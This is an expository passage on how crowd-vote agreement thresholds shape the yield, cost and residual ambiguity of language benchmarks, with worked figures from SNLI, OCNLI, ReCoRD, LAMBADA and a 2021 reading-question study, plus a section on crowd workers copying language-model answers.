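If a misleading phrase in a clear item leads 90% of workers to the same wrong answer, five workers will choose that answer unanimously 59% of the time. That is as often as they would unanimously choose the right answer to an item that only 10% misread, so the builders cannot distinguish the two items by counting votes. They can guard against this by also requiring the votes to match the author's answer, provided the author knows the right one. Builders who let the workers set the gold label lack this safeguard, which may explain why some of the unanimous label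 corrections that Northcutt and colleagues rechecked were wrong.

Workers with similar backgrounds can also agree on items that are ambiguous to the public. Suppose the public is evenly divided on 200 items, but everyone in the builders' pool of workers shares one reading of 40 of them. Those 40 items will pass however many votes the builders buy. Requiring five unanimous votes would leave 50 of the 200 ambiguous items, compared with 12 if the votes were independent, so five votes from this pool filter no better than three independent ones. With ten votes, residual ambiguity would still be 4.8% instead of 0.05%.

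Beigman Klebanov and Beigman suspected something like this in the 2005 challenge. The experts were graduate students or faculty in computational linguistics, a small and probably uniform group to use as a standard for how people typically read. They marked several clumsy statements as false that some crowd workers thought were good enough. One said that a violinist "was born in Polish", where the text called him Polish-born. The experts may have been stricter because they were used to looking for flaws in language software.

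Crowd workers are a more varied group, but those who see a task at the same time may resemble one another. The researchers collected 20 votes per item in two batches, with the same pay and instructions, and the batches differed so much that a model fitted to one failed on the other. They suggest that the mix of people on Mechanical Turk changes with the day and hour. If so, test builders can make votes more independent at no extra cost by collecting them at different times.

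### Workers who ask a language model

A newer threat to independence is that several workers may get their answers from the same language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured model use in an online survey in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a model, or who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere. By this measure, 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used a model for at least one written answer. All participants on both platforms had approval rates above 98%. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is far too large to be chance. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. Some of them may have been working together, or one person may have been using several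 accounts, and either would break independence even without a language model.

These figures are for written answers, while the votes in an agreement filter are usually multiple-choice. The flagged participants did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct, against 90.9%), although three leading chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of the flagged participants used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. The difference matters to builders because careless clicking causes disagreement, which removes clear items, whereas copied answers create false agreement, which lets ambiguous items in.

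Copied votes are also harder to notice than copied prose. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model, and about a third of the 44 had become suspicious because several workers' answers were very similar. Identical answers don't raise the same suspicion in a multiple-choice task, because the builders hope workers will agree. Control questions with known answers also offer little protection, since a model will usually get them right.

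The effect on the filter could be large. Suppose that 40% of workers give every item to the same model and copy its answer, while the rest judge for themselves. An item that would otherwise split evenly gets 70% of its votes for the model's answer, and five workers agree on it 17% of the time instead of 6%. If 80% of workers copy, five agree on it 59% of the time. At that rate, 118 of the 200 evenly split items in the earlier example would remain and would make up 13% of the test.

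It would not help much if the workers used different models, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies label items from the collection for which Nie and colleagues had gathered 100 human votes each. Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the majority of those votes, and then estimated how many independent votes would carry as much information as the panel:

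*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

*k* is the number of voters, and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. The panel is equivalent to *k* independent votes if φ is 0 and to one vote if φ is 1. On the main set of 1,000 items, φ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models at that level of correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Nie and colleagues deliberately collected contentious items. But unanimous answers to contentious items are a problem for a builder who wants to filter those items out, even when the answers are defensible.

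Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of items, about twice as many as the models. This estimate may be too high, because Kohli simulated each panel by drawing votes at random from the 100 collected for an item. It therefore leaves out any extra similarity between workers who would share a panel in practice.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

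Even workers who read every item themselves may vote alike if they see a model's answer first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowd workers to tag quotations from community discussions in New York with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, with five workers on each quotation. When workers couldn't see the tags GPT-4 had proposed, only 8% of those tags were chosen by all five. When the researchers highlighted GPT-4's proposals on the screen, the figure rose to 38%, though the quotations were no clearer.

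Seeing GPT-4's suggestions also made the workers' labels a worse test of GPT-4 itself. The researchers compared its tags with the workers' majority labels using F1, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. If workers consult a model without telling the test's builders, that model may likewise score too high on the finished test.

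## How fast does the yield fall as the threshold tightens?

The yield, the share of candidate items that survive the filter, falls with each additional matching vote required. This is partly because more voters catch more ambiguous items, and partly because a careless mistake on a clear item becomes more likely.

### Careless votes

Suppose each worker slips on a clear item with probability *e*, independently of the others. The item survives a unanimous vote of *k* workers only if none of them slips, which has probability

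(1 − *e*)ᵏ.

If each worker slips on 5% of clear items, requiring unanimity keeps 86% of those items with three workers, 77% with five and 60% with ten. Allowing one dissent in five keeps 98%, because two of the five workers rarely slip on the same item.

A slip rate of 5% is realistic. When Nie and colleagues collected their 100 votes per item, they mixed in hidden control items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier voters had agreed. Their workers had passed a test on five easy items and saw the correct label whenever they got a control item wrong, but their accuracy on the control items still levelled off at about 92%. Some of the 8% of answers marked wrong may have been defensible minority readings, so the true slip rate was probably a little lower. At a slip rate of 8%, requiring unanimity would keep 78% of clear items with three workers, 66% with five and 43% with ten.

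The next table adds a 5% slip rate to the earlier example of 800 clear items and 200 on which workers split evenly. Slips don't affect the evenly split items, because each vote on them is already a coin flip.

| Rule | Clear items that survive | Evenly split items that survive | Yield | Residual ambiguity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of three | 686 | 50 | 74% | 6.8% |
| At least four of five | 782 | 75 | 86% | 8.8% |
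| All of five | 619 | about 12 | 63% | 2.0% |
| All of ten | 479 | fewer than 1 | 48% | 0.1% |

Requiring five unanimous votes instead of three removes 67 more clear items and about 37 more ambiguous ones, a tradeoff many test builders would accept. Requiring ten instead of five removes another 140 clear items and only the last 12 ambiguous ones.

### Items that divide people to different degrees

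Real items do not fall neatly into two groups. Let *p* be the probability that a worker gives the expected answer to an item. Under unanimity, the yield is the mean of *p*ᵏ over the candidates. If *p* is 0.9 for every item, the yield is 0.9ᵏ. If *p* varies between items but averages 0.9, the yield is higher.

For example, suppose that everyone gives the expected answer on half of the items and 80% of workers do on the other half. The average is still 90%, but five workers will be unanimous on 66% of the items instead of 59%. Requiring more unanimous votes removes items only from the second half, so the yield falls quickly at first and then levels off near 50%.

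A common way to describe this kind of variation is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, used it to model how often workers confirm that a photograph shows the object named in its label. If *p* follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, the yield is

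*a*/(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*a* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1).

Each factor is the probability that the next worker agrees, given that all the previous ones did. When *b* is 1, most of the terms cancel and the yield is *a*/(*a* + *k*). Beta(9, 1) has a mean of 0.9, with half of the items above 0.93 and a thin tail of contested ones. It gives a yield of 9/(9 + *k*):

| Unanimous votes | Yield if *p* = 0.9 for every item | Yield if *p* follows Beta(9, 1) |
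| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 59% | 64% |
| 10 | 35% | 47% |

The yield falls more slowly in the last column because the early votes remove mostly contested items, and workers agree more easily on the rest. The first worker gives the expected answer on 90% of items. The sixth gives it on 93% of the items where the first five all did, and the eleventh on 95% of the items where the first ten all did.

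People therefore also agree less on the surviving items than the votes suggest. Engstrom and colleagues compare such items to fair coins that land heads ten times in a row, which nobody can tell from two-headed coins without flipping them again. Nie and colleagues did the equivalent in a pilot study by collecting 50 new votes on each of 100 SNLI items whose five original labels all matched. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when voters split evenly between two answers. The average was 0.31, about what a 94–6 split gives. Items on which only three of the five original labels matched averaged 0.80, like a 76–24 split. The unanimous items were therefore much clearer, but new voters still sometimes disagreed about them, in some cases no doubt through carelessness.

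### Yields in inference tests

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reports five labels for each of about 57,000 sentence pairs in SNLI, the writer's own and four extra. Requiring all five labels to match, rather than at least three, lowers the yield from 98% of these pairs to 58.3%. Careless workers cannot explain most of the gap, because the researchers restricted the task to about 30 workers they trusted after finding random guessing in an early batch.

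The SNLI paper used the majority rule and did not report how many pairs had exactly four matching labels. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026) counted these pairs in the development sets (the parts used to tune models) of SNLI and MultiNLI, a similar collection drawn from ten kinds of text. *OCNLI* (Hu, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) followed the same procedure in Chinese, with language students from Chinese universities as both writers and checkers. It tried four ways of getting writers to produce sentences, so its yields appear as ranges.

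| Dataset | At least three of five | At least four of five | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI, development set | 98% | 83% | 55% |
| MultiNLI, development set | 98% | 82% | 58% |
| OCNLI | 98–99% | 81–85% | 57–64% |

The three datasets give very similar yields, although their texts, languages and workers differ. Raising the threshold from three matching labels to four lowers the yield by about 15 percentage points, and raising it from four to five lowers it by about 25 more. The second drop is larger because pairs with exactly one dissenter are much more common than pairs with two.

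The SNLI counts also show that people agree more on some pairs than on others. If *p* were the same for every pair, a 55% unanimous share would require *p* = 0.887, and four labels would match on 35% of the pairs and three or fewer on 10%. The real shares are 28% and 17%. If *p* instead varies across pairs with a Beta(6.1, 1) distribution, 55% are still unanimous, and the predicted shares are about 28% and 16%. If that distribution also held for more votes, requiring ten unanimous votes would keep 38% of the pairs, compared with 30% if *p* were the same for every pair.

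### GAP, the Story Cloze Test and ReCoRD

Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) built the GAP dataset, described in *Mind the GAP*, from Wikipedia passages that contain a pronoun and two names. Three raters said whether the pronoun referred to the first name, the second, both or neither, or that they were not sure. All three agreed on 73% of the passages, and two of the three agreed on another 25%. The researchers dropped only the remaining 2%, so requiring unanimity would have removed another 25%.

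Most of that quarter was probably usable. An expert linguist labelled 30 passages, agreed with the raters on 28 and judged one to be ambiguous. In a random sample of 30, the raters would have disagreed with each other on about eight. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of the dissenting votes were mistakes. The final dataset is about half the size of the original pool, mainly because the researchers removed passages for other reasons, such as balancing male and female pronouns.

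The Story Cloze Test lost far more cases to its filter. The test comes from *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016). Workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote a right and a wrong ending, and a model has to pick the right one. Three other workers rated each complete story −1, 0 or 1 for how much sense it made. The researchers kept a case only if the right ending got three 1s and the wrong ending got three 0s. This left 3,742 of 13,500 cases, or 28%.

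Six ratings had to come out as intended for a case to be kept. A yield of 28% would be expected if each rating did so 81% of the time, independently of the others, so individual workers may have agreed with the writers fairly often. The rule also dropped some clear cases, because a wrong ending failed if even one worker rated it −1.

People scored 100% on the surviving cases, which Mostafazadeh and colleagues attribute to the filter removing all borderline cases. As with DynaSent, the human score partly reflects how the cases were selected.

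To build the reading test *ReCoRD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) used a program to make 770,000 questions from news articles by blanking out a name in a sentence. They removed the 68% that a reading model of the time could answer, which left 244,000. They then had a worker answer each remaining question, and workers got half of them, 122,000, right. The researchers put about 100,000 of these in the training data and had a second worker answer each of the other 22,000, which they intended for the development and test sets. The second workers got about 20,000 right.

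The jump from 50% to 91% is an extreme example of what happens when *p* varies between questions. If every question had a 50% chance of getting the expected answer, the second worker would have kept only 11,000. But the first worker had already removed most of the questions that nobody could answer, many of which were probably faulty because a program had written them. A third vote would have removed even fewer questions.

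The researchers read 100 of the questions that survived the two votes and found that 6 were still ambiguous. One was based on an article in which the head of Wesfarmers, an Australian company, suggested that the rival supermarket chain Aldi might not be paying its fair share of tax. The question is whose tax rate was almost 31% over the past three years. The gold label is Aldi, and both workers chose it, but a reader could argue equally well for Wesfarmers.

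### Why yields from different tests are hard to compare

The yield depends on the pool of candidates as well as on the rule, and a poor pool gives a low yield under any rule. The yields of 28% in the Story Cloze Test and 73% in GAP therefore do not show that one filter was better than the other.

*KLUE* (2021), a collection of Korean language tests, compares its own inference test with KorNLI, an older one translated from English. Four people labeled a sample of pairs from each. All four matched the gold label on 71% of the KLUE pairs but only 38% of the KorNLI pairs. Labelers often reported that they did not quite understand one of the two sentences in a KorNLI pair. The variation in *p* matters here too. Single KorNLI labels matched the gold label 64.5% of the time, so if all pairs were equally difficult, all four labels would match it on only 17% of them, rather than 38%.

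The yield also depends on the kind of question. *SessionIntentBench* (2025) has four tasks about online shoppers' intentions, each with 14,000 questions and three votes per question. After the researchers reduced the answers to two options, the share of unanimous questions ranged from 35% in one task to 72% in another. The lower figure is not far above the 25% that random guessing would give. A builder who required unanimity on that task would lose about two thirds of the questions and could not put much trust in the rest.

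Published yields also reflect items dropped for reasons other than disagreement. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a cell biology test, had three annotators with PhD-level training in the field review 7,923 candidates and kept the 6,077 that all three approved, a yield of 77%. All three rejected another 1,303. They disagreed about only the remaining 543, so a majority rule could have raised the yield to at most 84%.

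*UrduMMLU* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for 17,565 exam questions in Urdu, each kept only if two annotators gave the same answer. The yield was 82%, but disagreement accounts for only about half of the losses. Many of the other rejected questions had text garbled in scanning or malformed answer options. On questions that both annotators could answer, they agreed 90% of the time, which is the better figure for estimating how many more questions would be lost if a third annotator also had to agree. Builders of a new test can measure their own agreement rate in a small pilot with their candidate questions, which is safer than using the yield from another test.

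### The cost per surviving item

Builders pay for the rejected items as well as the ones they keep. If a candidate costs *w* to write, each vote costs *v*, and the yield is *y*, the cost per surviving item is

(*w* + *kv*) / *y*.

Hu and colleagues paid about 4.2 US cents for each pair of sentences and 2.8 cents for each label, so a candidate with four labels cost 15.4 cents. The next table shows what each rule would cost at these prices, using the yields from the part of OCNLI whose writers followed the same instructions as MultiNLI's.

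| Rule | Yield | Candidates needed for 10,000 items | Cost per surviving item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least three of five | 98.6% | 10,142 | 15.6 cents |
| At least four of five | 82.2% | 12,165 | 18.7 cents |
| All five | 62.1% | 16,103 | 24.8 cents |

Each surviving item costs 59% more under unanimity than under a majority rule. The builders buy the same number of votes per candidate under both rules, so the whole difference comes from candidates they pay for and then drop. For a test set of 10,000 items, the difference is about $920, which a research group could probably afford. When writing costs more, rejected items cost more too. Workers on the Story Cloze Test earned an average of 10 cents for writing a case, so at a yield of 28% the writing alone cost 36 cents per surviving case.

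Builders can pass part of this cost on to the writers. In *Crowdsourcing Question-Answer Meaning Representations* (Michael, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2017), workers wrote questions about a sentence, and two other workers checked each question. Both checkers accepted 85.5% of 155,122 questions. Writers got a basic payment for a required number of questions and a bonus for each additional one that passed. If builders paid writers only for items that pass, the cost per kept item would be *w* + *kv*/*y*, or 22.2 cents instead of 24.8 in the unanimous OCNLI example.

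The scheme encourages careful writing, but under unanimity writers also lose pay when checkers make mistakes. If four checkers each err on 5% of items, a writer whose items are all clear would still lose 19% of the pay.

### Stopping at the first dissent

Under unanimity, a single dissenting vote removes an item, so test builders can save money by collecting votes one at a time and dropping an item as soon as a worker disagrees with the expected answer. The same items survive as if every worker had voted on every item.

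The second vote is needed only if the first one matched, the third only if the first two did, and so on. If *y*ⱼ is the yield after *j* unanimous votes, the average number of votes per candidate is

1 + *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₖ₋₁.

When *p* follows Beta(9, 1), this comes to 2.7 votes instead of three (a saving of 9%), 4.2 instead of five (17%), or 7.0 instead of ten (30%). The saving grows with the number of votes because more candidates drop out before the end. In the OCNLI example, stopping early would cut the average from four labels to about 3.2 and the cost per surviving item from 24.8 cents to between 21 and 22. The saving is modest because most pairs pass the first few votes and the builders have already paid for the writing. With WinoGrande's yield of 68% and prices of 20 cents to write a question and 3 cents to check it, writing accounts for more than two thirds of the cost, so stopping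 early saves even less.

A rule that allows one dissent in five can save votes on the items it keeps as well as on those it drops. The builders can drop an item at the second dissent, and they can accept one after four matching votes without paying for the fifth. A unanimity rule requires all five votes on every item it keeps.

Stopping early saves much more when most candidates fail. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, wanted passages from novels whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. They checked each passage in three steps and dropped it at the first failure:

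1. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word. About 85% of the passages failed.
2. A second person did the same. Another 6–7% of the original passages failed.
3. Up to ten people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. If anyone found the word, the passage failed, which removed another 3–5%.

About one passage in 25 survived the filtering. The first reader guessed the word in about 15% of the passages, and the second guessed it in more than half of those that remained, because the first had removed most of the passages that nobody could guess. A pilot showed that one reader was not enough, since an especially able or lucky person sometimes guessed a word that most people would miss.

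Workers earned 2.2 cents per guess in the first two steps and 0.75 cents per sentence judged in the third. Running every passage through both readings and all ten sentence checks would have cost about 12 cents per passage, or $3 per surviving passage. With the early stops, the cost at these rates is at most 80 cents per surviving passage. Paperno and colleagues report an actual average of $1.24; platform fees and other overheads may explain the difference.

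The researchers also found that moving the third step earlier cost more. Most words are hard to guess from one sentence, so most passages would have gone to all ten people before reaching a reader who could reject them for 2.2 cents. It is usually best to start with the check that rejects the most items for the money.

Sultan, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *ParallelPARC*, collected every vote, and their figures show what stopping early could have saved. They had a language model write pairs of paragraphs about scientific processes that might be analogous, such as how solar panels and photosynthesis work. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers counted it as an analogy only if all three said it was one. They paid $1,804 for votes on 828 pairs and got 310 analogies, at $5.82 each. The yield of 37% was low partly because they deliberately included pairs that another model had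 rated unlikely to be analogies.

The three workers gave the same verdict on 78.6% of the pairs, which means they unanimously rejected about 41%. One vote would have been enough to drop each of those. Stopping at the first rejection would have cut the number of votes by 35% to 39% and lowered the cost per analogy to between $3.50 and $3.80. But the researchers also used the complete votes to measure how well their model filtered the pairs, and stopping early would have lost some of that information.

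Collecting votes one at a time also takes longer, because each round has to finish before the next can start. Builders can't send out single items as they come up for another vote, because workers need time to learn a task and want enough work to make that worthwhile. *Crowd-based Multi-Predicate Screening of Papers in Literature Reviews*, a 2018 study of crowd workers who decide which papers belong in a review, advises that batches of fewer than ten items rarely make sense. This minimum hardly matters with thousands of candidates, but a small test may have only a few items left in the last rounds.

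Stopping at the first dissent also makes the threshold hard to loosen later. If the yield is too low, builders who have all five votes can recover many items at no cost by accepting those with one dissent. Builders who stopped early have to buy the missing votes to tell an item with one careless vote from an item on which most people would have disagreed.

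## What happened when the same questions were filtered at several thresholds?

Yields from different tests are hard to compare because each test starts with different candidates. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, applied several thresholds to the same candidates and scored both people and language models at each one. They mainly wanted to know how to get crowd workers to write harder reading questions, so they collected questions in four ways. The effect of a stricter threshold depended on the collection method.

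### Four ways of collecting questions

The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to four groups. Everyone read passages from sources such as letters, telephone conversations and fiction, and wrote two four-option questions about each one.

- The baseline group worked from written instructions and a few examples.
- The justification group also explained, in one to three sentences, how to reach the right answer and what made the question challenging.
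- The expert-feedback group took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three practice rounds. After each round, three experts graded some of each writer's questions for clarity, difficulty, creativity and tempting wrong answers. The top 80% of writers got feedback and went on to the next round.
- The crowd-feedback group followed the same course, but experts graded only the tutorial and the first practice round. The best 20% of the writers graded the later rounds.

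Each group wrote about 1,500 questions for the final dataset. In the two feedback groups, only about a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial went on to write questions for it.

The researchers chose multiple-choice questions over inference items because they wanted high agreement. Two inference labels can both be plausible with no way to rank them, but a reader of a multiple-choice question only has to pick the most likely of four answers.

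### Five votes for the gold label, six for the human score

The researchers collected ten blind votes on each of 500 randomly chosen questions per group. Voters could mark a question as invalid. To set the gold label, the researchers drew four of the ten votes at random, added the writer's answer and took the majority. They dropped a question if no answer had a majority or if the majority called it invalid, which removed between 4% and 7% of the questions.

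They measured human accuracy with the other six votes, so that no vote was used both to select a question and to score people on it. They counted the majority answer among the six as the human answer. A majority vote hides most individual mistakes, so a typical worker would probably score lower than the human figures below.

The paper does not define "unanimous", but the term must refer to the five votes behind the gold label. If all ten votes had to match, people would score exactly 100%, because six of those votes make up the human score, but they scored between 98.6% and 99.3%. In each group, the five gold-label votes matched on two to four questions where the majority of the six human-score votes did not agree with them. The paper labels its middle category "more than 80%" agreement, but its text describes high agreement as at least four votes out of five, which includes exactly 80%.

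### Yields and scores

The researchers tested two models, neither of which was trained on the new questions. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was trained on questions from school English exams, and its scores are averages over six training runs. UnifiedQA was trained on 15 question-answering datasets. The gaps are in percentage points, and because of rounding, some are 0.1 away from the difference between the scores beside them.

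| Group | Rule | Questions left of 500 | People | RoBERTa | Gap | UnifiedQA | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Majority | 482 | 95.9% | 87.2% | 8.7 | 92.5% | 3.3 |
| Baseline | Four of five | 436 | 97.7% | 89.3% | 8.4 | 94.0% | 3.7 |
| Baseline | Unanimous | 340 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 7.0 | 96.2% | 2.9 |
| Justification | Majority | 471 | 95.5% | 86.7% | 8.9 | 90.9% | 4.7 |
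| Justification | Four of five | 419 | 97.8% | 89.5% | 8.3 | 93.1% | 4.8 |
| Justification | Unanimous | 307 | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 | 95.8% | 2.9 |
| Crowd feedback | Majority | 472 | 94.8% | 83.5% | 11.3 | 90.5% | 4.3 |
| Crowd feedback | Four of five | 410 | 96.8% | 86.2% | 10.6 | 93.6% | 3.2 |
| Crowd feedback | Unanimous | 277 | 98.6% | 88.9% | 9.7 | 97.1% | 1.4 |
| Expert feedback | Majority | 464 | 92.8% | 80.6% | 12.2 | 89.8% | 3.0 |
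| Expert feedback | Four of five | 383 | 98.2% | 84.7% | 13.5 | 92.9% | 5.3 |
| Expert feedback | Unanimous | 271 | 99.3% | 85.4% | 13.9 | 92.5% | 6.7 |

Requiring unanimity kept 68% of baseline questions and 54% of expert-feedback questions, close to the yields of SNLI and OCNLI. At every threshold, the filter removed a larger share of the harder questions.

Requiring unanimity narrowed the gap between human and RoBERTa scores on baseline questions from 8.7 to 7.0 points, but widened it on expert-feedback questions from 12.2 to 13.9. RoBERTa's scores rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 4.9 and 4.8 points. The gaps moved in opposite directions because human scores rose by 3.2 points on baseline questions and 6.5 on expert-feedback questions.

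### Which errors the filter removed

Subtracting the unanimous questions from the full sets gives approximate scores on the questions that had a majority but at least one dissenting vote:

| Questions | Number | People | RoBERTa | UnifiedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, unanimous | 340 | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Baseline, contested | 142 | 88% | 75% | 84% |
| Expert feedback, unanimous | 271 | 99% | 85% | 93% |
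| Expert feedback, contested | 193 | 84% | 74% | 86% |

RoBERTa did about equally badly on the contested questions in both groups, but on the unanimous ones it missed 8% of baseline questions and 15% of expert-feedback questions. Expert feedback had therefore produced more questions that people found clear and the model still got wrong. This was partly hidden under a majority rule because the contested questions lowered the human score too.

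Requiring unanimity removed about 56% of RoBERTa's errors in both groups, but it removed only 29% of the questions in the baseline group, compared with 42% in the expert-feedback group. Errors were therefore more concentrated in the questions removed from the baseline group. Nie and colleagues had found a stronger concentration in inference items, where the accuracy of 2020 models fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Nangia and colleagues cited that work as a reason to focus on high-agreement questions.

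Some of the removed errors were probably defensible answers to ambiguous questions, but many of the contested questions seem to have been sound. The majority of the six other voters still matched the gold label on 88% of them in the baseline group and 84% in the expert-feedback group. That majority should match the gold label only about half the time when a question is evenly ambiguous between two answers, so such questions made up at most about a quarter of the contested questions in the baseline group and a third in the expert-feedback group. Many of the others may have drawn a dissenting vote because someone read carelessly or missed a subtle point, and some of the model's errors on them were real mistakes.

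### The second model

UnifiedQA shows the same contrast between the two groups. When the filter changed from majority to unanimous agreement, people's lead over UnifiedQA narrowed slightly on baseline questions, from 3.3 to 2.9 points, but more than doubled on expert-feedback questions, from 3.0 to 6.7. People matched the gold label on about 18 more of the unanimous expert-feedback questions than UnifiedQA did, but on four or five fewer of the contested ones. Their lead under the majority rule was therefore about 14 questions out of 464, or 3.0 points.

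The threshold therefore changed which collection method looked best. Expert-feedback questions had the smallest UnifiedQA gap of the four groups under a majority rule and the largest under unanimity. A test builder who wanted room for models to improve might have concluded from the majority-rule results that the feedback was a waste of money. The researchers' main result, that the gap for expert feedback was on average twice the baseline gap, applies only to unanimous questions. With a majority rule, the ratio was 1.4 for RoBERTa and 0.9 for UnifiedQA.

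Most of the change in the gaps came from requiring four matching votes out of five. For expert-feedback questions, that step removed 81 questions and widened the RoBERTa gap by 1.3 points and the UnifiedQA gap by 2.3. Requiring unanimity removed another 112 questions and widened the gaps by only 0.4 and 1.4 points more.

With RoBERTa, crowd feedback looked nearly as good as expert feedback, but UnifiedQA scored 97.1% on the crowd-feedback group's unanimous questions, the highest of the four groups. The crowd graders were probably too inconsistent to identify good writers. Their chance-corrected agreement on the grading scale was 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the experts. Asking for justifications didn't help either. In a sample of 100, about half were copies or near-copies of others, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question".

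Two other measurements suggest that the expert-feedback questions were harder for reasons that have little to do with ambiguity. In the first, the researchers gave RoBERTa the passage and the answer options without the question. After some training on each group's questions in this form, it chose the right answer for 70% of baseline questions and 52% of expert-feedback questions. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers also estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 90 models of varying strength. The expert-feedback questions had the highest median difficulty of any group, though they were still easier than those in two existing reading tests, CosmosQA and QuAIL.

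### What the questions cost

Writers earned $1.75 per question in the baseline group and $2 in the justification group. Including training and practice rounds, each final question cost $3.76 with expert feedback ($4.23 counting the experts' time) and $5 with crowd feedback. Each vote cost another 37.5 cents, so the ten votes on a question cost $3.75, more than twice the pay for writing a baseline question.

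Someone building a dataset who only wanted to filter questions would need four votes besides the writer's, at a total of $1.50 per question. Before platform fees and bonuses for voters, each surviving baseline question would then cost $3.37 under a majority rule and $4.78 under unanimity. For expert-feedback questions, the cost rises from $5.67 to $9.70. The gap between the two groups would shrink in a larger dataset, because training costs would be spread over more questions and trained writers earn the same $1.75 per question as baseline writers. If training costs became negligible, an expert-feedback question that passed the unanimity rule would cost about $6.

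With expert feedback, 500 candidates also yielded about 40 clear questions that RoBERTa got wrong, compared with 27 in the baseline group. But each cost about $66, compared with $60 for the baseline, so the extra training would have saved money only in a larger dataset.

### How far the result carries

The sets are small, so a shift of 1.7 points amounts to about eight questions, and another random sample of 500 could easily have given a smaller shift or none. The difference between the two RoBERTa gaps under unanimity, 13.9 and 7.0 points, is less likely to be due to chance. Nangia and colleagues published the votes and model predictions for every question, so other researchers can test other thresholds, such as all ten votes.

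Some of the same researchers later ran a larger study with a similar design. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, collected 4,340 questions about passages from seven sources. Half came from writers who were trying to fool UnifiedQA. The researchers used two of five votes to filter each question and the other three to measure human accuracy. Requiring at least one of the two filtering votes to match the writer's answer kept 90.3% of the questions, and requiring both kept 65.7%. The stricter rule widened the average gap between people and eight models from 12.8 to 14.9 points.

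The gap between human and model accuracy also widened for the ordinary questions, from 7.5 to 8.8 points, unlike the RoBERTa gap for baseline questions in 2021. This may be because people scored only 89.0% on the ordinary questions before the stricter filter, which left more human error to remove. The writers had also passed a writing test graded by the researchers, so they were not comparable to the untrained baseline group. The gap widened in 11 of the 14 sets formed by dividing the questions by passage source and writing method. It narrowed most for ordinary questions about passages from graduate and law school entrance exams, where people had the highest initial score of any set, 94.1%.

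It is less clear whether the pattern holds outside reading questions. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021), linguists set new constraints for writers of inference items after each round of collection. By the end, a RoBERTa model trained on older inference data scored 87% on baseline items, 82% on items from the group with linguists, and 84% on items from writers who could also chat with the linguists. Involving linguists also lowered agreement among the workers, from a kappa-like score of 0.71 to about 0.64. Parrish and colleagues doubt that noise explains the lower model scores, because other workers had validated the items. But they kept every item with a majority, so some of the added difficulty could be ambiguity. Scoring the unanimous items separately would have helped show how much.

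Models have also improved greatly since 2021, so a current model would probably answer nearly all the unanimous questions in all four groups correctly, leaving little or no gap between the groups to compare. This problem is now common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that the leading models were hard to tell apart on 29 of 60 text benchmarks.

Two recent tests show how an agreement threshold affects comparisons between newer models. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents know when to ask before acting. Its three annotators agreed unanimously on 79 of 156 scenarios and split two to one on another 70. Every model scored lower on the split scenarios, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on the unanimous scenarios alone as on both kinds together (rank correlation 0.96). Unanimity made more difference in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy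 Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025). In one part of that test, all five raters agreed on 68% of the items, and four of the five agreed on the rest. Many models scored close to the maximum on the unanimous items, and the strong ones differed mainly on the items with one dissenter, which a unanimity rule would have removed.

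## Does a stricter threshold make the test easier?

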